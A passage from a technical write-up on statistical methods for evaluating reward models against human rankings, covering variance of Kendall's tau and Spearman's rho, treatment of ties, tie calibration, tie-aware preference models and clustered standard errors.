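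Degeneracy is rare. It occurs if the reward model orders the whole population exactly as people do, because every item's own tau is then 1 and $k_1$ is always zero. Pohle and colleagues call the degenerate cases for these coefficients pathological. Near-perfect agreement is a more practical concern, because the normal approximation then requires more data.

The large-sample theory requires no moment conditions, which is useful because reward model scores may include extreme values. Ties change the variance formulas but do not prevent a normal limit.

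### Testing whether scores and ratings are independent

If scores carry no information about ratings, and neither has ties, the function simplifies to

$$k_1(x,y) = \big(2F_X(x)-1\big)\big(2F_Y(y)-1\big).$$

For a random item, each factor is uniform between −1 and 1 and has variance 1/3. The factors are independent, so $\mathbb{E}[k_1^2] = 1/9$. Multiplying by 4 gives 4/9, so tau's large-sample variance is $4/(9n)$.

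Rho has the same $k_1$ in this case, and multiplying by 9 gives a variance of $1/n$. As Pohle and colleagues point out, under independence the two coefficients become almost perfectly correlated in large samples, with rho about 1.5 times tau. Rho's standard error is also 1.5 times tau's, so its larger variance does not make it a less efficient test.

An exact variance for tau is also available. Hoeffding's formula for U-statistics of order 2, which *Fast estimation of Kendall's Tau and conditional Kendall's Tau matrices* (2022) uses, is

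$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\tau) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\big(2(n-2)\zeta_1 + \zeta_2\big),$$

where $\zeta_1$ is the variance of $k_1$ and $\zeta_2$ is the variance of the kernel for a single pair. Under independence $\zeta_1$ is 1/9. The kernel is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so $\zeta_2$ is 1. Substituting these values gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\tau) = \frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}.$$

For $n = 20$, this variance is $(2 \times 45)/(9 \times 20 \times 19) = 0.0263$, so the standard error is 0.16. The large-sample formula gives 0.15. Treating the 190 pairs as independent would give $1/\sqrt{190} = 0.07$, less than half the correct value.

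In the Chatbot Arena results for 20 language models, NaiveVerbosityModel, the baseline that favours longer answers, had a tau of 0.29 with the human ranking. That is 1.8 standard errors above zero, and unrelated rankings would give a value at least this far from zero about 7% of the time. Its rho of 0.34 is weaker evidence of association. The exact variance of rho under independence is $1/(n-1)$, so the standard error is 0.23, and unrelated rankings would give a rho at least this far from zero about 14% of the time. Athene-RM-70B's tau of 0.82 is five standard errors above zero.

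Pohle and colleagues checked the large-sample tests by simulation. Tests at the 10% level should reject true independence in 10% of samples. With 50 continuous observations, the tests based on tau rejected it in 11% to 13% of samples and those based on rho in 11% to 12%. Part of tau's excess probably comes from using 4/9 instead of the exact variance, which by itself would raise the rate to about 11%. The exact formula is just as easy to use and is better in small samples.

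Rejecting independence does not show that tau differs from zero. Suppose human ratings are uniform between −1 and 1, and the reward model's score equals the rating for a random half of the items and its negative for the other half. Tau is zero, but scores and ratings are dependent. An item with rating $y$ has an own tau of $|y|$ if its score equals the rating and $-|y|$ if the sign is reversed, so $\mathbb{E}[k_1^2]$ is 1/3, three times its value under independence. A 5% test based on the constant 4/9 would reject in about 26% of large samples. These rejections would be correct about independence, but they would not be evidence of a non-zero tau.

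### Intervals around a non-zero tau

The variance constants 4/9 and 1 apply only under independence, so they are unsuitable for a confidence interval around a tau such as 0.6. The variance usually falls as agreement strengthens, because most items' own taus are then close to 1.

The size of this effect is known exactly for bivariate normal data, in which scores and ratings each follow a normal curve and have a linear relationship. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, give a formula for the variance of tau that they credit to Esscher. It produces these standard errors:

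| True tau | Standard error, 20 items | Standard error, 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.162 | 0.068 |
| 0.2 | 0.156 | 0.065 |
| 0.4 | 0.137 | 0.056 |
| 0.6 | 0.105 | 0.042 |
| 0.8 | 0.064 | 0.023 |

With 100 items and a true tau of 0.8, an interval based on the variance under independence would be about three times too wide.

The standard error depends not only on tau and the number of items but also on how much own taus vary between items. Data with the same average own tau can differ greatly in this variation. The table might suggest that tau and the number of items are enough to determine the standard error. A widely used approximation, which Fieller, Hartley and Pearson derived for bivariate normal data in 1957, can give the same impression, as can Bonett and Wright's modification from 2000. According to Pohle and colleagues, Borkowf had shown by 2002 that such approximations are inaccurate.

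The bivariate normal formula can understate the standard error of tau when a reward model works well on some items and fails on others. In one example, ratings are uniform, and the score equals the rating for a random half of the items and is a random number from the same range for the other half. The true tau is 5/12, or 0.42. An item's own tau, calculated over only the pairs that include it, averages 0.67 for the well-scored items and 0.17 for the rest, and varies considerably within the second group. With 200 items, the standard error is 0.055, while the bivariate normal formula gives 0.038 for the same tau. A nominal 95% interval based on that formula would contain the true value only about 83% of the time.

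This pattern is plausible for reward models, which may do well on familiar prompts and poorly on others. In this example, even the variance computed under independence understates the true variance, so evaluators can't assume that a standard shortcut is conservative and should estimate the variance from the data.

### Estimating the variance

Methods for computing confidence intervals for tau and rho were surprisingly hard to find until recently. Hoeffding had derived the limit distribution of tau with or without ties, and of rho without ties, but a limit distribution gives an interval only if its variance is known or can be estimated. Pohle and colleagues found variance estimators for tau in earlier work but none for rho. They also point out that R's standard correlation test function gives a confidence interval for Pearson's correlation but only tests independence for tau and rho.

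Their estimator follows directly from the theory. It replaces the population shares $F_X$, $F_Y$ and $F_{XY}$ with the shares in the sample, calculates $k_1$ for every item, and averages the squares. For tau, this amounts to computing each item's own tau within the sample and measuring how much these values vary. The 95% interval is then

$$\hat\tau \pm 1.96\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{4}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat k_1(X_i,Y_i)^2.$$

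The calculation for rho uses $k_1^{(\rho)}$ and the factor 9. Pohle and colleagues prove that both variance estimators are consistent. They also cover data with ties and provide an R package.

Near 1 or −1 the distribution of tau becomes skewed, because the coefficient has little room to move in one direction. The Fisher transformation stretches the scale near these limits:

$$z(\hat\tau) = \frac12\log\frac{1+\hat\tau}{1-\hat\tau}.$$

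The standard error of $z$ equals the standard error of tau divided by $1-\hat\tau^2$. The evaluator computes the interval for $z$ and converts its endpoints back to the tau scale. For a tau of 0.82 with a standard error of 0.06, the plain 95% interval runs from 0.70 to 0.94 and the transformed one from 0.66 to 0.91. The transformed interval extends further towards zero and cannot exceed 1. The method gives no interval when the sample tau is exactly 1, because the transformed value is then infinite.

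Pohle and colleagues tested 90% intervals on 1,000 simulated samples per setting. Their continuous data came from four distributions: a bivariate normal, one with heavy tails, one with tails so heavy that the mean does not exist, and one with a strongly skewed second variable. When the true tau was between −0.4 and 0.4, plain intervals contained it in 86% to 90% of samples of 50, and in 89% to 91% of samples of 800. The next table gives coverage for a true tau of 0.8, with plain intervals before the slash and Fisher-transformed intervals after it.

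| Data | 50 observations | 200 observations | 800 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% / 91% | 88% / 88% | 89% / 89% |
| Heavy tails | 89% / 91% | 89% / 89% | 90% / 90% |
| No finite mean | 84% / 86% | 87% / 88% | 90% / 90% |
| Skewed | 93% / 93% | 90% / 90% | 91% / 91% |

With 1,000 samples, chance can move a coverage rate by about 2 percentage points, so most of these results are compatible with 90%. Coverage falls clearly short only for data without a finite mean, where the transformation raises it by about 2 points at 50 observations. Results for rho were similar. Pohle and colleagues recommend using the transformation generally because it helps near the limits and makes little difference elsewhere.

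The results support these intervals for samples of a few hundred independent items and, with slightly less confidence, for samples of 50. They do not cover samples of 20, the size of the Chatbot Arena comparison, or the smaller samples in some comparisons of reward models.

The same approach can compare two reward models on the same items. Suppose models A and B have taus of 0.42 and 0.47. Their errors are likely to be related, because an unusual item can lower both coefficients, so checking whether their separate intervals overlap is a poor test. Pohle and colleagues prove that several rank correlations from one sample are jointly normal in large samples. The standard error of the difference is therefore approximately

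$$\frac{2}{\sqrt n}\,\mathrm{SD}\big(k_1^{A} - k_1^{B}\big),$$

where SD is the standard deviation over items. If the two models struggle with the same items, much of the variation cancels and the comparison can be far more precise than either tau alone.

### Tau or rho

Sample tau is unbiased, but sample rho is not, because it includes a small contribution from tau. Without ties, its expected value is

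$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\rho] = \frac{(n-2)\rho + 3\tau}{n+1}.$$

When agreement is positive, tau is usually smaller than rho, so the sample rho tends to be lower than the population rho. For bivariate normal data with a tau of 0.82, the population rho is 0.96, but the expected sample rho with 20 items is 0.94. Athene-RM-70B had a tau of 0.82 and a rho of 0.93 over 20 language models, which is close to this pattern. The bias shrinks as the sample grows, but it can make rhos from lists of different lengths hard to compare.

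Xu and colleagues used both coefficients to estimate the Pearson correlation $r$ of bivariate normal data. They converted tau with $\sin(\pi\hat\tau/2)$ and rho with $2\sin(\pi\hat\rho/6)$, then compared their errors theoretically and in 500,000 simulated samples per setting. Both estimates were biased towards zero in small samples, and the one based on rho was more biased. An estimator that combined tau and rho had the least bias.

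In small samples, rho had a lower mean squared error than tau when the correlation was weak and a higher one when it was strong. As the sample grew, tau had the lower error over a wider range of correlations.

In large samples, tau is at least as efficient as rho at every value of the true correlation. Efficiency is the variance of the Pearson estimate, the best available for normal data, divided by the variance of the rank-based estimate. Both coefficients have an efficiency of $9/\pi^2$, or 0.91, when the true correlation is zero. As the correlation approaches 1 or −1, tau's efficiency falls to 0.83 and rho's to 0.69, so rho needs about 19% more items than tau to reach the same precision.

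Tau also resisted contamination better than rho. Xu and colleagues mixed a small share ε of outliers into normal data. The outliers had a spread 100 times as large and no correlation between the two variables. As outliers become more extreme, the expected value of tau approaches $1-2\varepsilon$ times its original value. For rho, the multiplier is about $1-3\varepsilon$ when ε is small. Rho falls further because it depends mainly on triples of observations, which are more likely to include an outlier than the pairs used for tau. With 5% outliers, a tau of 0.60 would fall to 0.54 and the corresponding rho of 0.80 to about 0.68.

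Ranks still offer good protection against outliers compared with raw values. When outliers are spread widely enough, their own correlation determines the expected Pearson coefficient, however small their share of the data. In samples of 50 with 5% outliers, Pearson's coefficient had by far the largest errors. Rho's errors were much larger than tau's when the underlying correlation was strong, but slightly smaller when it was close to zero.

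These comparisons only moderately favour tau for reward models that agree fairly well with people. Human ratings are rarely bivariate normal, and evaluators usually care about the ordering rather than an underlying Pearson correlation. Tau's lack of bias and its direct relation to pairwise accuracy are stronger reasons to prefer it, because they do not depend on the distribution of the data.

Evaluators also can't reliably convert one coefficient into the other. Xu and colleagues collect inequalities from earlier work which show that, in a long list without ties, a tau of 0.6 is compatible with any rho from 0.40 to 0.92. A study that reports a rho of 0.8 may therefore have found more or less pairwise agreement than one that reports a tau of 0.6, even though the two values correspond closely in normally distributed data.

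## Ties and coarse human ratings

Most of the formulas so far assume that no two items share a score or a rating, but coarse ratings break this assumption. On a five-point scale, two randomly drawn answers share a rating at least 20% of the time, and more often if raters favour some points over others. When labels only mark answers as correct or incorrect, at least half of all pairs tie, and 82% tie if nine answers in ten are correct. Chatbot Arena voters can also declare a tie directly. Reward models produce ties too, especially language models used as judges that give whole-number scores.

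### How often ties occur

Machine translation research has good figures on ties, because it tests automatic metrics that score translations much as reward models score answers. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) analysed data from the 2022 metrics competition of WMT, an annual machine translation workshop. Expert translators marked the errors in 13 to 15 translations of each text segment, and the number and severity of the errors determined each translation's score. The table gives the share of pairs with equal scores among translations of the same segment.

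| Source of the scores | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translators | 53% | 42% | 44% |
| GEMBA-GPT-4, which asks GPT-4 for a score | 70% | 47% | 60% |
| MaTESe, which predicts individual errors | 72% | 40% | 81% |
| Metric-X, which predicts a decimal number | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

In 66% to 77% of the human ties, neither translation had any errors, so ties should become more common as translation systems improve. Ties are also more common within a segment than across the dataset, presumably because an easy sentence gets many perfect translations. When Deutsch and colleagues compared all the German translations with one another, instead of only those of the same segment, the share of ties fell from 53% to 34%. Evaluations that compare answers to the same prompt may face the same problem.

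### Three versions of tau

As before, C is the number of pairs that people and the reward model put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders. Let $T_h$ be the number of pairs tied only in the human ratings, $T_m$ the number tied only in the reward model's scores, and $T_{hm}$ the number tied in both. The three common coefficients differ only in the denominator:

$$\tau_a = \frac{C-D}{C+D+T_h+T_m+T_{hm}}, \qquad \tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_m)}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

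Tau-a, the coefficient used so far, divides by the total number of pairs, so each tie pulls it towards zero. Tau-b divides by the geometric mean of the number of pairs that people rate differently and the number that the reward model scores differently. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma excludes all tied pairs.

Suppose half the answers in a large dataset are correct, and a reward model with continuous scores puts every correct answer above every incorrect one. No ordering could agree better with the labels. Half of all pairs contain one correct and one incorrect answer, and the reward model ranks all of these pairs correctly. The other half have tied labels. Tau-a is therefore 0.5, tau-b is $0.5/\sqrt{0.5 \times 1} = 0.71$, and gamma is 1. The next table gives the highest values that a reward model with no tied scores can reach on different labels.

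| Human labels | Tau-a | Tau-b | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, 50% correct | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Binary, 90% correct | 0.18 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Five-point scale, all points equally common | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1 |

A tau-b of 0.42 could thus be a perfect result on one dataset and a mediocre one on another. If a reward model correctly orders 80% of the pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, gamma is 0.6 whether half or 90% of the answers are correct, but tau-b is 0.42 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Tau-b values are comparable across datasets only if the labels have similar tie rates.

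Tau-b can reach 1 only when the reward model ties exactly the same pairs as people do. Pohle and colleagues prefer gamma because it reaches 1 whenever the two orderings never conflict, but gamma may be based on a small and unrepresentative share of the pairs. Ties also lower the maximum value of Spearman's rho. If tied items receive their average rank, as is usual, rho is 0.87 for the perfect reward model on balanced binary labels.

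The choice of coefficient can change the apparent strength of a relationship much more than the evidence that it exists. In counts of two plant species on 100 forest plots, Pohle and colleagues found a tau-a of 0.12, a tau-b of 0.20 and a gamma of 0.30. The tests of independence gave p-values of 0.024, 0.025 and 0.035, respectively.

### Testing for independence when there are ties

Those p-values required a correction, because the constant 4/9 in the large-sample variance of tau holds only for data without ties. Let $\zeta(X)$ be the probability that two random items have the same value of $X$, and $\zeta_2(X)$ the probability that three do. If the values of $X$ have shares $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, these are the sums of $p_k^2$ and $p_k^3$. Write $u_X = 1-\zeta(X)$ for the probability that two items differ and $v_X = 1-\zeta_2(X)$ for the probability that three are not all equal, with $u_Y$ and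 $v_Y$ for the same probabilities of $Y$. Pohle and colleagues prove that when scores $X$ and ratings $Y$ are independent, the limiting variances of $\sqrt n$ times the coefficients are

$$\sigma^2_{\tau_a} = \frac49\, v_X v_Y,$$

$$\sigma^2_{\tau_b} = \frac49\cdot\frac{v_X v_Y}{u_X u_Y},$$

$$\sigma^2_{\gamma} = \frac49\cdot\frac{v_X v_Y}{(u_X u_Y)^2}.$$

For a continuous reward, both tie probabilities are zero. A balanced binary label has $\zeta = 1/2$ and $\zeta_2 = 1/4$, so the variance of $\sqrt n\,\hat\tau_b$ under independence is $\frac49 \times \frac{3/4}{1/2} = \frac23$. A nominal 5% test that uses the no-ties variance of 4/9 rejects independence when $\sqrt n\,|\hat\tau_b|$ exceeds 1.96 × 0.667 = 1.31. The true standard deviation is 0.816, so this threshold is 1.6 standard deviations from zero, and the test rejects about 11% of the time when the reward and label are independent.

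| Coefficient | Correct variance | Rejection rate of a 5% test that uses 4/9 |
|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | 1/3 | 2% |
| Tau-b | 2/3 | 11% |
| Gamma | 4/3 | 26% |

For tau-b with a binary label, the error doesn't depend on the share $p$ of answers that are correct. $1-\zeta_2$ is $3p(1-p)$ and $1-\zeta$ is $2p(1-p)$, so their ratio is always 3/2 and the variance is 2/3. If the reward model also gives only two scores, the variance is 1 and the uncorrected test rejects 19% of the time. If the reward scores have no ties and the human ratings are spread equally over a five-point scale, it rejects 7% of the time. Spearman's rho with average ranks avoids the problem because its limiting variance under independence is 1 with or without ties.

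### Ties in the reward model's scores

Pairwise accuracy also needs a rule for ties. When people always state a preference but the reward model sometimes gives both answers the same score, an evaluator can count the tie as wrong, give it half credit or drop the pair. If A is the accuracy, 2A − 1 equals tau-a when ties get half credit and gamma when the evaluator drops them. Counting ties as wrong gives $(C-D-T_m)/(C+D+T_m)$, a version of tau that WMT used for several years. Deutsch and colleagues call it $\tau_{10}$, after the year it was introduced.

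The rule for counting ties can change which reward model looks better. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He et al., 2026) tested nine video reward models on 8,000 pairs of videos. Each pair contained an original video and a version made worse, for instance by shuffling its segments or using a weaker video generator. The paper's main results count ties as wrong. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracies and tie rates.

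| Reward model | Pairs tied | Ties wrong | Half credit | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | very few | 73% | about 73% | about 73% |
| VisionReward | 21% | 58% | 69% | 73% |
| VideoScore2 | 27% | 48% | 61% | 66% |
| LiFT | 61% | 20% | 50% | 50% |

VisionReward moves from seventh place to second if the evaluator drops ties. LiFT is right on half of the pairs it separates, which is what guessing would achieve, but it scores only 20% because its ties count as errors. Breaking those ties at random would raise its score to 50%.

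Half credit for a predicted tie is the best rule for choosing between two answers, because a system that has to return one of them must break the tie, and a random choice is right half the time. Dropping ties favours a reward model that gives equal scores to both answers in the hardest pairs. *Think Before You Score* (2026) drops predicted ties from its main results for images and adds a version with half credit, while *IRPM* (2026), which trains a judge to score single text answers, gives half credit throughout. The IRPM judge tied on 8.2% of pairs when it scored each answer once, but on 0.47% when the researchers averaged eight sampled scores. Accuracies from such studies are hard to compare unless the studies also report tie rates.

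### When people and metrics both tie

WMT repeatedly changed how it treated ties. It used $\tau_{10}$ from 2010 to 2012 and again from 2017 to 2020, gamma in 2013, another variant from 2014 to 2016, and tau-b in 2021 and 2022. Deutsch and colleagues applied several variants to the same English–German data. The table gives the ranks of four of the 18 metrics, including a dummy metric that gave every translation the same score. The last column is their own proposal.

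| Metric | Tau-a | Tau-b | $\tau_{10}$ | Gamma | Calibrated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| COMET-22 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 9 | 1 | 15 | 1 | 6 |
| MaTESe | 12 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 4 |

The two metrics with many ties, GEMBA-GPT-4 and MaTESe, lead under tau-b and gamma but rank close to last under $\tau_{10}$. That statistic counts a metric's tie as an error, or ignores the pair if people tied it too. Breaking MaTESe's ties at random would raise its $\tau_{10}$ from −0.46 to about 0.15.

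Some of MaTESe's success under tau-b comes from undefined values. If a metric gives every translation of a segment the same score, the numerator and denominator of tau-b are both zero, so tau-b is undefined and in practice evaluators leave the segment out of the average. MaTESe's average therefore covered 773 segments, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On those 773 segments, Metric-X had the higher tau-b, 0.296 against 0.281. Deutsch and colleagues also showed that developers could exploit this. When they rounded Metric-X's scores into a few equal-width groups, its average tau-b rose substantially as difficult segments dropped out.

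The human labels can cause the same problem. If a language model gives five answers to each prompt and each has an independent 90% chance of being correct, all five are correct on 59% of prompts. Tau-b is undefined on those prompts, so the average covers mainly the questions on which the language model sometimes fails. As the language model improves, more easy prompts drop out of the average. Setting undefined values to zero would keep the prompts but penalise a reward model for giving equal scores to equally good answers.

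### Credit for predicted ties

Deutsch and colleagues propose a form of pairwise accuracy that also counts a pair as correct if people and the metric both tie it:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{eq}} = \frac{C+T_{hm}}{C+D+T_h+T_m+T_{hm}}.$$

The new accuracy is never undefined. In the paper's example, people give six translations the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it gets six pairs wrong because it separates the four translations that people consider equal. The two metrics have almost the same tau-b (0.78 and 0.77), and gamma is higher for the second (1, against 0.78 for the first). The new accuracy is 93% for the first and 60% for the second.

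If higher scores are better, though, best-of-n sampling with the second metric would return the translation that people like most, while the first metric would return their second choice. Giving equally good answers different scores does no harm in best-of-n sampling, but it may matter in RLHF, where the difference pushes the language model towards one answer even though people have no reason to prefer it.

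The new accuracy has a weakness of its own, because metrics with decimal scores almost never tie. Without a further adjustment, the dummy metric that tied everything would have ranked fourth of the 18, well ahead of Metric-X in eleventh place, because people tied 53% of the pairs. To make the comparison fairer, Deutsch and colleagues treat small differences in a metric's scores as ties. Their procedure, tie calibration, chooses the threshold ε as follows:

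1. Compute the accuracy with the metric's original scores, so that only equal scores count as ties.
2. List all pairs in order of the difference between their two scores, from smallest to largest.
3. Go down the list and turn each pair into a tie. The pair now counts as correct if people also tied it and as wrong if they did not.
4. After each group of pairs with the same difference, recompute the accuracy.
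5. Keep the difference that gave the highest accuracy as ε, and report that accuracy.

In the example, the second metric starts with nine correct pairs. With ε = 1, five neighbouring pairs become ties. People also tied three of these, so the metric gains three correct pairs and loses two, and its accuracy rises from 60% to 67%. A threshold of 2 gives the same result, and larger thresholds give lower accuracy. For real datasets, the search uses a single threshold for all segments. Sorting the pairs takes most of the computing time, but using a random 10% of the pairs gave almost the same thresholds and accuracies.

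### Objections to tie calibration

Tie calibration selects ε on the same data used to rank the metrics. Deutsch and colleagues defend this because it treats all metrics equally, but it makes the reported accuracy a best case. They also tested whether a threshold for BLEURT-20 carries over from one year to another. For English–German, using the other year's threshold changed accuracy by about 2% in relative terms. For Chinese–English, the thresholds did not transfer, probably because people tied 23% of the pairs in 2021 but 41% in 2022. A developer therefore can't rely on a threshold from a different dataset to judge whether a new score difference is meaningful.

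Treating two items as tied when their scores differ by no more than a threshold may not produce an ordering. With scores of 1, 2 and 3 and a threshold of 1, the first two items tie and so do the last two, but the first and third do not. The method also assumes that a given score difference means the same thing everywhere on the scale. When ties are common, the results fall into a narrow range. All 18 metrics in the German data had calibrated accuracies between 53.4% and 60.5%, and the dummy metric had the lowest.

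Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), one of whom helped invent calibrated accuracy, point out in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* that it gives a trivial difference between two translations as much weight as a serious one. In data from WMT's 2024 competition, a control metric that read only the translation, and so could not check its accuracy against the source text, ranked sixth of 26 under calibrated accuracy. In the 2023 English–German data, two additional rounds of human annotation ranked only fifth and eighth, behind several automatic metrics.

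The proposed alternative, Pairwise Difference Pearson, pools the score differences between translations of the same segment over all segments and computes a single Pearson correlation between the human and metric differences. Under this measure, the control metric fell to 16th place, and the additional human annotations came first and second. These are sensible checks, although the second assumes that people are better judges than the metrics. The new measure is also more sensitive to extreme scores, and it rewards metrics for matching the size of human score differences, which is stricter than ordering the translations correctly.

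WMT later used calibrated accuracy alongside Pearson correlations. For *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to pick the better of two videos or declare a tie. They reported the accuracy of VideoReward and other reward models with and without the human ties. Reporting both figures is more informative than reporting either alone, because they measure different things.

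### Dropping human ties or modelling them

Dropping human ties, like leaving out close pairs, limits an evaluation to clear preferences. Suppose people tie 40% of pairs, and the reward model orders 80% of the others correctly. Its error rate is 20% on the clear cases, but it contradicts a human preference on only 12% of all pairs. On a dataset without ties, the same accuracy would mean a 20% error rate on all pairs. Publishing the five counts (C, D and the three kinds of tie) would let readers compute any of these figures.

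Developers face a similar choice when training reward models. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan et al., 2024) reports that annotators for Meta's Llama 3 chose among four strengths of preference, but the developers merged the two strongest and discarded the rest. The discarded labels included evidence that some answers are about equally good.

The Bradley–Terry model has no probability for a tie. Rao and Kupper's extension from 1967 adds a parameter θ greater than 1. If Δ is the score of answer A minus that of answer B, then

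$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\Delta - \log\theta), \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-\Delta - \log\theta),$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) compares this with Davidson's model from 1970, which instead keeps the ratio of the two win probabilities the same as in the Bradley–Terry model.

Liu, Liu and colleagues trained VideoReward with Rao and Kupper's model and θ = 5, which makes a tie 67% likely when two scores are equal. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained under the same settings often gave very different scores to pairs of videos that people had rated as tied, whereas the Rao–Kupper model gave most of these pairs nearly equal scores. *Reward Lightning* (2026), another video reward model, uses the same method and θ.

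Forcing people to choose does not remove the problem. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) considers annotators who have no tie option and pick at random when two answers seem tied. With θ = 5 and a true score difference of 2, A wins 60% of comparisons and 38% are ties, so A receives 79% of the forced choices. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model would estimate the difference from these choices as 1.3, and would estimate true differences of 1 and 4 as 0.6 and 3.1. The order of the answers stays the same, so no rank correlation would reveal the error, but RLHF depends on the size of the gaps.

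A tie can also mean that both answers are good or that both are bad. When *SoliReward* (2025) trains a video reward model, it uses only the ties between two good videos. Penalizing the model for scoring these videos differently discourages it from giving a few videos extreme scores, which a video generator could later exploit. The paper leaves out ties between two bad videos because treating them as equal could make the model less able to tell videos apart.

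Liu, Pan and colleagues reject Rao and Kupper's model as needlessly complicated. They argue that a reward model doesn't have to predict ties, and that θ requires tuning, as would the extra parameters for finer scales. They keep the Bradley–Terry loss and code a tie as half a win for each answer, which favours giving the two answers equal scores. This is valid if labels are right on average. For example, if 80% of people prefer A, annotators could call the pair a tie 40% of the time and choose A the other 60%, because the average label would be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8.

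One experiment used 32,768 training pairs and varied the share of ties. Compared with no ties, a 25% share raised accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference comparisons, from 83.2% to 84.9% for a Gemma model and from 76.6% to 76.7% for a Llama model. A 50% share lowered both results slightly. Accuracy on held-out data from the training source improved at every share from 25% to 75%, by up to 1.7 percentage points. Training on ties alone failed because a reward model can fit them perfectly by giving every answer the same score. An existing reward model supplied the labels, so the experiment does not show how ties from people would affect training.

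*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which have seven levels from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Its model learns thresholds that divide the range of score differences into seven intervals, the middle one for answers that are about equal. With only three levels and symmetric thresholds, the model becomes Rao and Kupper's, with log θ as the threshold. Learning the thresholds from the data also addresses the objection about tuning.

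Three simpler methods also use the strength of a preference, for example by giving strong preferences more weight. The version with symmetric thresholds beat the best of them in seven of twelve comparisons across three language models, two datasets and two benchmarks. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, it predicted the exact level of preference 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The best figures for simpler models with thresholds added after training were 16.1% and 48.7%. Modelling the levels therefore clearly helped to predict how strongly people preferred an answer, but it did not reliably improve predictions of which answer they preferred.

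## Dependent comparisons and what resampling studies show

Human preference data often violate the independence assumption behind the usual standard errors for accuracy and tau. A confusing prompt may cause errors on several pairs of answers, an annotator's unusual taste affects all of their votes, and one language model's answers may appear in hundreds of comparisons. When errors are correlated, a dataset contains less information than the same number of independent comparisons would.

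### Effective sample size

Five ranked answers form ten pairs. Suppose the reward model's scores are unrelated to the human ranking. Each pair then contributes 1 or −1 to tau with equal probability, which is a variance of 1, and ten pairs from ten separate prompts would have an average with variance 0.1. Pairs from the same five answers overlap, though. Two pairs that share an answer have a correlation of 1/9 (the quantity $\zeta_1$ in Hoeffding's formula), and each pair shares an answer with six of the other nine. The variance of tau is therefore

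$$\frac{1}{10}\left(1 + 6 \times \frac19\right) = 0.167.$$

Over 200 such prompts, the average tau has a standard error of 0.029. Treating the 2,000 pairs as independent would give 0.022.

This overlap exists even if all prompts are equally difficult. Differences in difficulty add a further correlation, which the design effect measures. For groups of $m$ comparisons, it is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho_c,$$

where the intraclass correlation $\rho_c$ is the correlation between the results of two comparisons in the same group. Dividing the number of comparisons by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 2,000 comparisons in groups of five and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the effective sample is about 1,100. For a reward model with 70% accuracy, the 95% interval widens from ±2.0 to ±2.7 percentage points.

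A weak correlation between votes in the same group matters more when the group is large. If 40 annotators each supply 50 of the 2,000 votes and the intraclass correlation is 0.05, the design effect is 3.45 and the effective sample size is about 580.

Collecting more comparisons within the same groups helps only up to a limit. With 400 prompts and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size can never exceed 400/0.2 = 2,000, however many pairs people judge per prompt. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of language models that edit code, repeated each of 36 tasks 13 times. Its design effects ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. With a design effect of 12.4, 468 results were equivalent to about 38 independent ones, barely more than the number of tasks.

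### Standard errors for grouped comparisons

A cluster-robust standard error corrects for grouping without requiring an estimate of the intraclass correlation. For pairwise accuracy, the calculation has four steps:

1. Score each comparison 1 if the reward model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and subtract the overall accuracy.
2. Add up these deviations within each prompt.
3. Square the totals and add them over all prompts.
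4. Take the square root and divide by the number of comparisons.

If the overall accuracy is 60%, a prompt with five comparisons is expected to have three correct results. A prompt with exactly three adds nothing to the variance. A prompt with five correct results is 2 above the expected number and adds the square of that difference, 4. The standard error therefore grows when successes and failures cluster by prompt.

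Miller (2024) applied an equivalent formula to question-answering benchmarks in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in ten languages, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. Grouping may therefore affect the standard error a lot or very little, and the number of questions per passage does not determine how much.

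The same calculation works for a tau computed over many answers, because in large samples tau behaves like an average over those answers. The evaluator replaces the deviations in accuracy with $k_1$, each answer's own tau minus the overall tau, and doubles the result. For an average of separate taus, one per prompt, the ordinary standard error already accounts for overlap within prompts, but not for annotators who judged several prompts.

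Another option is a statistical model with a separate random effect for each group. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends checking the model against Miller's formula, because the model assumes that all groups have the same internal correlation. That assumption may not hold, since some passages may have highly redundant questions and others not.

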